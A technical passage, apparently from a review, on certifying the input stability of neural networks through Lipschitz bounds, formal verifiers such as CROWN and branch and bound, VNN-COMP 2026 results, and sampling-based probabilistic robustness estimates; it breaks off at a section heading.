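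On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks had an ordinary accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%. Its upper bound on the global constant was 15.8, compared with more than ten million for a standard network. A search for steep places showed that the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was reasonably tight. The search found an average local constant of only 3.7, so local bounds could help. Huang and colleagues' certified accuracy of 60.7% suggests that they help slightly.

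The theorem does not carry over to regression. Suppose the cliff in the example network reflects the behavior of a real valve, so the network should output 0.4 at x = 0.8 and 1.65 at x = 1.3. Local constants certify both inputs with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, since the slope is 0.5 throughout both balls. A global constant would have to be at most ε/δ = 0.5 to certify them with the same thresholds. The network's outputs at the two inputs could then differ by at most 0.25, but the correct values differ by 1.25, so the network would be wrong by at least 0.5 at one of the inputs.

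The difference is that a classifier only has to get the sign of the score right. It can spread the change from one label to the other over the whole gap between the points, whereas a regression network has to match the values themselves. If the reference function rises by h over a width w, a network accurate to within e can have a global certificate only if

h ≤ εw/δ + 2e.

The lower limit on ε in the previous section implies that any network that is globally stable with these thresholds misrepresents the valve, so the conflict is not specific to Lipschitz constants.

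GloRo Nets avoid the corresponding problem at the boundary between labels by returning "cannot certify" there. Their version of global robustness lets two nearby inputs have different outcomes if one outcome is "cannot certify". A regression system could similarly reject readings near the valve, use a fallback for them, and rely on local constants elsewhere.

### Networks with a small constant by design

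Much recent work sets the Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterwards. Usually, each layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to achieve this. Developers can add a penalty to the training objective, but this only brings the weights close to the target. They can also compute the weights from other parameters with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, or use an optimiser that moves only among permitted matrices.

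Orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input, are best for this purpose. The layer product is loose when different layers stretch different directions, but an orthogonal layer treats all directions alike. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls the resulting product a "meaningful certificate" and uses it for networks that label each part of an image separately.

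Another approach keeps the semidefinite condition but reduces the computation enough to use it in training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a digit classifier with a certified Lipschitz constant of 10.3 and 97.8% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its method lowered the bound from 35.45 to 13.58.

The highest certified accuracies come from networks with Lipschitz constant 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained orthogonal networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. They also report results for BRONet, a leading design from 2025. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the same radius as before, 36/255.

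| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net, 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The figures have improved substantially since 2021, and the last row shows that a network with a strict global constant can also be accurate. However, these figures are for a small radius. At 108/255, three times as large, the same LipNeXt network's certified accuracy falls to 55.8%.

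The results are weaker on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The largest LipNeXt network reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which reached 41.0% ordinary and 22.4% certified accuracy. Training for a larger guaranteed radius therefore also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

Transformers do not fit this approach easily because their attention layers multiply the input by weights they compute from that same input. The slope therefore grows with the size of the input, as it does for x², and has no upper limit over all real inputs. Sensor inputs have limited ranges, so a finite constant exists for them, but it may be large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

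All these accuracies are for classifiers, which can widen their margins to compensate for a small constant. For the pressure network, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, an engineer would instead set the constant to at most ε/δ = 2, for example by doubling the output of a network with constant 1. If the true relation is 0.5x, this limit does not reduce accuracy, and it rules out the cliff. If the valve is real, the output can rise by only 0.2 while the true value rises by 1.05, so the network is wrong by at least 0.425 at one end of the rise.

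## Formal proofs for one network over one region

A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope in a region to every point in it. A verifier, a program that proves or refutes properties of a network, uses the individual weights and can often give a tighter result.

To check local stability at x₀, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ δ and ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ > ε. Finding one refutes the condition, and showing that none exists proves it. In the three-unit example network, f(3) = 2.5, so with x₀ = 3, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the verifier has to find an input between 2.95 and 3.05 whose output is above 2.6 or below 2.4, or show that there isn't one.

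To rule out counterexamples, verifiers compute bounds that are certain to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. If the bounds are too wide, a verifier that relies on them alone may be unable to decide whether a property holds, but any property it reports as holding does hold. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) calls such a verifier incomplete. A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time. Interval propagation and linear bounds are incomplete methods, while mixed-integer encoding and branch and bound are complete.

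### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. For the example network at x = 3, it gives the following ranges.

| Unit | Range of the unit | Output weight | Range of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 2.95 to 3.05 | 0.5 | 1.475 to 1.525 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1.95 to 2.05 | 10 | 19.5 to 20.5 |
| ReLU(x − 1.1) | 1.85 to 1.95 | −10 | −19.5 to −18.5 |
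| Sum | | | 1.475 to 3.525 |

The sum allows the output to deviate from 2.5 by 1.025, ten times the tolerance, so the method fails to prove the condition. The true deviation is at most 0.025, but the method overestimates it because it treats the units as independent. Its upper limit combines the second unit's value at x = 3.05 with the third unit's value at x = 2.95, and no single input gives both.

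*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a review of 46 studies by Newcomb and Ochoa, describes a framework that runs several incomplete verifiers in parallel and keeps only the overlap of their intervals for each unit. The overlap is valid because every interval contains all the unit's possible values. Tighter intervals for the hidden units would not help here, because those intervals are already exact and precision is lost when they are added up.

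### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this loss by describing each unit as a linear expression in the input instead of a pair of numbers. At x = 3 all three units are on throughout the ball, so the output is

0.5x + 10(x − 1) − 10(x − 1.1) = 0.5x + 1.

The method cancels the large terms before it computes the output's lowest and highest values. These are 2.475 and 2.525, so the maximum deviation is exactly 0.025 and the condition holds.

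A unit whose input z can be negative or positive within the region needs an approximation. If z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses ReLU(z) between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The method then works backwards from the output to the input. At each unit it substitutes the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight, until only a linear function of the input remains. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

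With δ = 0.05, the ball is exactly as wide as the cliff in the example network, so at most one unit is undecided, and the linear bounds are exact at every input for suitable values of α. With a larger radius, the bounds can be loose. At x = 1.05 with δ = 0.1, both the second and third units are undecided. The output is 1.025 and can change by at most 0.55, so the condition holds for ε = 0.6. With α = 1 for the second unit and α = 0 for the third, CROWN bounds the change by 1.05, which is no better than the interval bound. The best values, 0.2 for the second unit and 0.8 for the third, reduce the bound to 0.65. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good values by gradient ascent, but here even the best values do not prove the condition, because 0.65 exceeds 0.6.

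### Mixed-integer encoding

The missing information is whether each undecided unit is on or off. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent this exactly. For each undecided unit with output y, it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y to equal z when a = 1 and to be 0 when a = 0. A solver can then maximise the output change over the ball. For x = 1.05 and δ = 0.1, it finds a maximum of exactly 0.55, which proves the condition. If a could also be a fraction, the constraints would allow any point between CROWN's lines, and the answer would again be 0.65.

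The mixed-integer program's running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, according to Wang and colleagues. Tight limits l and u help because they fix some units as active or inactive in advance and strengthen the constraints on the rest. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore computes these limits with linear bounds first, and uses mixed-integer programs only on smaller networks.

### Branch and bound

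Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with exact case distinctions. If the linear bounds do not settle the problem, the verifier picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two, one with the unit off and one with it on. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier repeats this until it has proved every subproblem or found a real counterexample.

For x = 1.05 and δ = 0.1, one split, on the second unit, is enough. If the second unit is off, x is between 0.95 and 1, the third unit is off too, and the output is 0.5x, so the largest change is 0.55. If the second unit is on, x is between 1 and 1.15, and linear bounds with α = 1 for the third unit also give 0.55.

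In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with every undecided unit. In practice, the verifier stops splitting a branch once its bound is tight enough to prove the property there, and it can process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The choice of which unit to split matters because some splits tighten the final bound far more than others.

Another complete approach lists all the linear pieces of a ReLU network and checks each separately. On one piece, the largest and smallest outputs occur at corners, so checking the corners is enough. In the same example, the corners are 0.95, 1, 1.1 and 1.15. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. It uses the pieces to prove that a controlled system settles at its resting point, a different property that control engineers also call stability.

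Verifiers differ considerably in which problems they can solve. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Of 2,500 problems for ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU verifiers, but only 42 by all five. For the three GPU verifiers, the corresponding counts were 2,308 and 948. An engineer whose verifier runs out of time therefore has good reason to try another.

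### From local proofs to a global one

In the first section, local checks implied global stability, but with half the radius and twice the tolerance, because the outputs at two points in the same ball may differ by as much as 2ε. Stricter local proofs avoid this loss.

Suppose cells of radius r cover the whole domain, so that every input is within r of the centre of some cell. At each centre c, prove local stability with radius r + δ and tolerance ε/2. Now take any two inputs x and x′ within δ of each other. The input x lies within r of some centre c, so x′ lies within r + δ of the same centre. The local proof covers both, and therefore

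‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(c)‖ + ‖f(c) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The network is then globally stable with the original δ and ε. For a single output, an engineer can instead bound the highest and lowest outputs over each enlarged cell and require that they differ by at most ε. This condition is slightly easier to satisfy, because the output at the centre need not be halfway between them.

In the example network, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the gentle slope of 0.5 allows r = 0.05, since 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.05) equals ε/2. A hundred cells cover the domain from 0 to 10. The proof succeeds for 97 and fails for the three between 0.9 and 1.2, whose enlarged balls include part of the cliff. The condition therefore holds for every input outside that interval. The true failure region runs from 0.9575 to 1.1425, so the covering argument locates this region but overestimates its width by about 60%.

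The number of proofs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 cells along each axis, a network with five inputs needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, proofs, one for each cell. At two seconds per proof, that takes 74 days on one machine, and a sixth input would increase it to four years. The proofs are independent, so they can run in parallel on many machines. Larger cells would require fewer proofs but make each one harder, because the local radius grows with the cell while the tolerance remains ε/2.

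*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project on aircraft collision avoidance that used such a covering. The project's developers wanted a network to give the same advisories as the lookup table it replaced. They fixed the two aircraft's speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, and divided the remaining three dimensions into 304,000 boxes. A fast incomplete verifier checked every box, and complete verifiers handled those it left undecided. Where the proof failed, the system used the table instead of the network.

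Christensen and colleagues checked a finer grid, but only at its points. This proves nothing about inputs between those points unless the system rounds every input to a grid point before passing it to the network.

### Encoding two copies of the network

The alternative is to let both inputs vary in a single problem. The verifier encodes two copies of the network, one with input x and one with input x′, and maximises the difference between their outputs subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ. The maximum is the smallest tolerance for which the network is globally stable. Reluplex used this approach, but such exact methods do not scale well. Wang and colleagues report that networks with more than 64 units could not be certified in a day.

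Approximating each copy separately does not work well either, because each unit's input now ranges over the whole domain. In the example network, the second unit's input runs from −1 to 9 and the third's from −1.1 to 8.9. If a verifier encloses each ReLU in both copies between CROWN's lines, the bound on the output difference for δ = 0.05 is 18.8, which is useless because the outputs only run from 0 to 6.

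Wang and colleagues solved this problem by adding variables for the difference between the two copies at every hidden unit. These differences are easy to bound because, as in LipSDP, a ReLU's output never moves further than its input. For the example network, a rise of at most 0.05 in x therefore changes the output by at most

0.5 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.525,

which is exactly the true maximum. The method is not always exact. In the paper's own example, a network with two inputs, it gave a range 1.38 times too wide, compared with 10.9 times for separate approximations. It certified networks with more than 5,000 units within five hours.

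Later work added branch and bound to this idea. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) propagates linear bounds on the differences backwards through the network and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on whether the difference at a unit is positive or negative, instead of on whether the unit is on or off. In a small example, splitting a unit in the usual way bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting its difference raised the lower bound to −0.067. On 817 problems, including some for ACAS Xu networks, the 2026 tool solved more in less time than tools that split individual units. It remains incomplete, because the sign of a difference does not determine whether either unit is on.

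Global properties were also difficult to state in a standard form, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language most verifiers take their problems in, could not express a property that applies the same network twice. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a more expressive version and defines precisely what each statement means. As verifiers adopt it, engineers will be able to give them the global condition directly.

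### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of the current limits of formal verification. In 2026 it had 24 main benchmarks and eleven teams, up from 16 benchmarks and eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

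The 94% figure depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of them involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights), and the winner solved all of those. Without them, its rate is 91%. The table shows its results on six other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
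| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The aircraft-parts benchmark is the closest to the delta-epsilon condition, since its networks output a number instead of a label. In some of its problems, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 problems.

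The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG-16 problems, some of which perturb only a single pixel. Such a small change leaves most units decided. The transformers are harder because they multiply values and use other functions that linear bounds enclose less tightly than ReLU. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

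SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much branch and bound contributes. It runs a standard attack and then tries linear bounds, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap may be because it ran without a GPU.

Most of these results concern small regions. The cersyve benchmark instead requires proofs over the whole state space of a controlled system. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, but its networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

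### Training for the property

Verification after training can only accept or reject a network. In property-guided training, developers state the property first and then train the network towards it. Affeldt and colleagues point out that translating the property into a training penalty by hand can lead to major discrepancies between what developers train for and what they verify. The Vehicle language avoids this by generating both the penalty and the problem given to the verifier from one statement of the property.

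The translation matters most when a property has several parts. Suppose a network exceeds the tolerance by 0.4 on one output and by 0.1 on another. The DL2 scheme from the first section adds these to give a penalty of 0.5, so correcting the smaller violation reduces the penalty to 0.4. A scheme that counts only the worst violation gives a penalty of 0.4 both before and after, so it doesn't reward the improvement. Affeldt and colleagues examined which schemes reward partial progress, checked many of their proofs by computer, and corrected errors in the earlier literature.

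Developers also have to choose the perturbed inputs at which to compute the penalty. An attack can supply bad ones, but training then corrects only the violations that the attack finds. Interval bounds cover the whole ball, but they also penalise the network for the looseness of the bounds. At x = 3 the example network satisfies the condition easily, yet its interval deviation is

0.05 × (0.5 + 10 + 10) = 1.025.

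If training changed only the output weights, lowering this figure to 0.1 would require cutting the sum of their absolute values from 20.5 to 2. The slope could then not exceed 2 anywhere, so training would rule out the cliff even if the valve is real, just as the global Lipschitz limit of 2 in the previous section would.

MTL-IBP, a current training method, combines an attack-based penalty with an interval-based one. The VNN-COMP 2026 report gives results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. The certified accuracy in those results is based on proofs by α,β-CROWN.

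| Radius per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the smaller radius, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier also left more than twice as many images undecided for it as for the other network. If most of those images are stable, the wide network is better. Its certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how many images the verifier can decide.

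### What a proof leaves out

Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Its output can therefore depend on the processor, the software library and the order in which the computer adds terms. In the example network at x = 1.1425, the largest output change exactly equals the tolerance of 0.1, so a rounding error could push it over.

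Proving a slightly stricter tolerance leaves room for rounding, as it does for the conversion error in the first section. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.0001, the verifier has to prove 0.0998 instead of 0.1. The limit on rounding must hold for every input, so comparing outputs on a test set does not establish it. Some tools account for rounding themselves. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, offers an analysis that remains valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

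Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers also fix the software version that computes the output, because results in borderline cases can differ between versions.

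The file format is another weak point. Verifiers usually read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. Roy and colleagues describe its semantics as "informal and constantly evolving", so a verifier and the deployed software could interpret the same file differently. VNN-LIB 2.0 partly addresses this by specifying what any network format must define for a property to have a precise meaning.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. False proofs are particularly hard to detect, because the organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's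 designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. A long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A proof covers only one evaluation of the network, but a controller acts repeatedly and its outputs affect its later inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, addressed this by combining verified bounds on a network's advisories with limits on how fast the aircraft can turn or accelerate. They then followed every possible encounter forward in time and showed that none could end in a near collision. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters with the same networks.

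## Evidence from attacks, sampling and statistical estimates

Formal verifiers can run out of time on large networks. Attacks and random sampling take much less computation because they only evaluate the network at particular inputs. Either method can refute the delta-epsilon condition by finding one counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the condition holds. Sampling can still support the weaker claim that violations are rare under a stated kind of noise.

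### Finding counterexamples

Take the three-unit example network at x = 0.96, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The cliff starts 0.04 away, so an upward perturbation d greater than 0.04 changes the output by

0.5d + 10(d − 0.04),

which exceeds 0.1 only when d is above 0.0476. Downward perturbations never break the tolerance here. The violations therefore occupy 0.0024 of an interval 0.1 wide, or 2.4% of the permitted perturbations. Fifty uniform random samples miss them all with probability 0.976⁵⁰, or about 30%.

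A gradient attack uses the network's slope to choose a perturbation. At x = 0.96 the slope is positive, so a single step to the upper edge of the interval, 1.01, raises the output as far as possible, by 0.125, which violates the tolerance. With many inputs and the maximum norm, the same step moves each input by δ, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each one and moves back into the permitted region whenever it leaves.

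An attack that follows the slope can also miss a violation. Suppose the example network had an extra spike, one unit high and 0.002 wide, centred on x = 3.021. A single gradient step from x = 3 to the edge at 3.05 would pass over the spike, and the slope of 0.5 at both ends would not reveal it. Sampling would do better, because at least one of fifty random samples would find a violation about 60% of the time.

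Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with this kind of weakness for *SoundnessBench*. They trained each network to misclassify planted points by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else, then discarded any planted point that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Several leading verifiers wrongly reported inputs with a hidden counterexample as verified, which exposed bugs in the verifiers. The benchmark also shows that a network can withstand strong attacks and still violate the condition.

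These networks are artificial, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces networks with counterexamples that attacks miss. On the more typical problems of the 2026 verification competition, a standard attack found most of the known counterexamples.

### The probabilistic condition

The probabilistic version of the condition allows violations as long as they are rare enough:

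P(‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ > ε) ≤ η.

Here n is random noise with a stated distribution, and η (eta) is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding the tolerance. The noise distribution replaces the input radius. The version for classifiers goes back to work by Webb and co-authors in 2018. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this version as the probability that the label stays correct under random perturbations.

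How often noise breaks the tolerance depends heavily on its distribution. At x = 0.96, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 breaks it 2.4% of the time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125, which puts 0.05 at four standard deviations, breaks it only 0.007% of the time, because most draws are close to zero.

The violation rate also depends on whether the input x is fixed or random. If x is uniform between 0 and 10 and the noise is uniform as before, 0.9% of all combinations of input and noise violate the tolerance. At x = 1.05, in the middle of the cliff, 81% of perturbations do. A system that spends long periods near 1 bar would therefore fail far more than 0.9% of the time.

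### How many samples are enough

Suppose the true probability of a violation is greater than η. Each independent sample then passes with probability less than 1 − η, and n samples all pass with probability less than (1 − η)ⁿ. If n is large enough to make this at most 0.05, a run without violations supports the claim that the probability is at most η, with 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − η) ≈ 3/η.

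If n samples contain no violation, they support an η of about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99%. Fifty samples without a violation at x = 0.96 support only an η of about 6% at 95% confidence, which is consistent with the true rate of 2.4%.

| η | Clean samples needed at 95% confidence | Time at 10,000 per second | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.03 seconds | 5 minutes |
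| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 seconds | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 50 minutes | 347 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.5 days | 95 years |

The required number of samples does not depend on the network's size or number of inputs, which is the method's main advantage over formal proof. But the samples must be independent and come from the noise the system will meet. The engineer must also fix n in advance and keep the samples out of training. Developers who retrain after each failure and test again on the same samples will eventually get a test with no failures, but it will be weak evidence of how the network handles new noise.

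For a small network, the noise model is a bigger problem than computing time. The one-in-a-billion result, like a radius of five standard deviations, holds only if the real noise is still Gaussian that far from the mean. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution is unknown.

Sampling can also help a verifier. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) combine it with linear bounds like those in the previous section. Their method solves some competition problems that leading formal verifiers could not, but with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty.

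### Typical noise and the worst case

With many inputs, the worst case can be far from anything that random noise is likely to produce. Consider a linear function that gives the same weight w to each of 216 inputs, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the output is

√216·wσ ≈ 14.7wσ.

In the worst case within a box of four standard deviations per input, every error is at its limit in the same direction, and the output changes by

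216 × 4wσ = 864wσ.

This is about 59 times the standard deviation of the output.

Suppose the tolerance is five standard deviations of the output. Random noise exceeds it about once in 1.7 million draws, but an attacker can reach it by moving every input only 0.34σ in the same direction, which is less than the typical error of a single sensor. The function is therefore very unstable under attack even though it is very stable under this noise.

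The low failure rate depends on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the output rises by a factor of 4.7, and noise exceeds the same tolerance in 29% of draws. A random test that draws errors independently would miss this. A shared power supply or a change in temperature could easily cause such a correlation.

Similar results hold for neural networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if the boundary between labels is nearly flat, a classifier with high-dimensional inputs can withstand random noise even when a small adversarial perturbation changes its label. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) derives lower bounds on the probability that a deep ReLU network keeps its label under a small random perturbation. For almost all inputs, these bounds rise rapidly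 with the input dimension.

Random sampling is a poor way to look for adversarial weaknesses. According to *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), the probability that a random perturbation reveals a weakness falls exponentially with the input dimension. So if many random perturbations cause no errors in an image classifier, this is good evidence that it is stable under that type of noise but almost no evidence that it is stable under attack.

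### Which version to use

For accidental noise, the probabilistic condition is usually more relevant, if the system can tolerate an occasional violation. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) argues that random uncertainty is often a better model of reality than an adversary. The worst-case condition can also be stricter than necessary, as the linear function shows. But the acceptable η depends on how often the network runs. At ten readings per second, an η of one in a million allows a violation every 28 hours on average.

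The worst-case condition is the right one against a deliberate attacker, but failed attacks are weak evidence that a network meets it, since a real attacker may use a better method. Developers can improve stability under attacks and under random noise together. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbations found by an attack, usually improved both kinds of stability but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Methods aimed at random noise preserved more accuracy but protected less well against attacks.

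Rare failures with severe consequences are the hardest to assess because, although a probability is meaningful for failures caused by noise, the acceptable probability may be too small to estimate. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives an illustrative hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft, in which the system may miss the runway in one approach in 10,000 but may report a wrong pitch angle in only one in a billion. A proof over a region helps because only the probability of noise outside that region must then be estimated.

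When proof isn't feasible, choosing samples carefully can reduce the number needed. The same paper tests a runway detector by sampling operating conditions, such as the distance to the runway, instead of perturbing pixels. An algorithm concentrates on the most informative conditions and fits a simple model of where the detector fails. After 33 iterations, it estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, which is 58 times the limit of one in 10,000. The researchers stopped early to illustrate what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support the limit. The reduction in samples relies on the fitted model, which could smooth over a narrow failure region like the cliff in the example network.

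### Bounds on the average error

Levene and Harris estimate a different quantity, the network's mean squared error over a whole data set with noisy inputs. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, calculate the error against the true values, and repeat this many times. Their bound, θ, is the smallest value that the error stays below with 95% probability. They express the noise as a multiple of each input's standard deviation in the data. For classifiers, they use the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

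| Network's task | Noise level at which θ is twice the noise-free error |
|---|---|
| US cancer death rate by year | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rate | 0.073 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1, the highest level tested |

These figures are for noise in every numerical input. If each input has only a 25% chance of being perturbed, the level for handwritten digits rises to 0.465.

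The first two networks are small demonstrations, each tested on the 31 data points used to train it. The cancer deaths network takes only the calendar year as input, and a noise level of 0.055 corresponds to an error of about half a year, which a real system would not make.

Levene and Harris also rank the networks with a "robustness index", which puts the cancer-death network first even though its error doubles at the lowest noise level of the five. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it reflects how early each error rises but not how far. The fitted curve for cancer deaths levels off at 242 times the noise-free error, and the one for heart disease at 2.2 times. θ itself is therefore more suitable than the index for comparing a network with a requirement.

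A rough failure rate follows from θ. If the mean squared error is at most θ, the share of data points with an error above R is at most θ/R². For cancer deaths, θ is 20.4, twice the noise-free error, so at most 20.4% of the points can be wrong by more than 10 deaths per 100,000. This bound applies to the total error, including the error the network makes without noise, and does not identify the inputs where the large errors occur.

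### The distribution of safe radii

Another approach still finds the worst case for each input, but also measures how it varies between inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a complete verifier to find each image's "critical ε", the largest input radius at which it provably keeps its correct label. They tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 on about 100 training and 100 test images for each of 12 handwritten-digit networks.

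Which of two networks is more stable can depend on the perturbation radius. At a radius of 0.012, one network kept its label on 100% of the training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for the first and 66% for the second. Most benchmarks compare networks at a single radius, which would have shown only one of these results.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If this held generally, engineers could estimate the share of unstable inputs from a modest number of images. But a test on about 100 images provides little evidence about the lower tail, where the least stable inputs are. Most of the adversarially trained networks also did not fit the distribution.

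The method is also slow, averaging about 3.5 hours of processor time per image even on the 12 digit-recognition networks. On a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the test images, and this rose to 62% after adversarial training with PGD.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, use these distributions to set a threshold. The engineer chooses the share of inputs that may fail, such as 5%, and finds the largest radius at which no more than that share fails. In tests on three networks that classify digits, identifying the more stable of two networks took about 100 images with the log-normal assumption and at least 200 without it.

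The radius can depend heavily on the share of inputs allowed to fail. For the example network with ε = 0.1 and inputs spread evenly over the domain, the radius is 0.2 if 5% of inputs may fail, 0.057 if 2% may fail, and 0.0095 if 1% may fail. The last radius is so small because the cliff occupies 1% of the domain. A log-normal curve fitted to the other 99% would not predict this drop.

Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers can choose an acceptable failure rate more easily than a radius. This may be true, but the resulting radius still has to cover the sensor noise. The rule of 3/n also applies to inputs. If 100 randomly chosen inputs all pass a formal check, up to 3% of inputs could still fail it.

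### Counterexamples that are not errors

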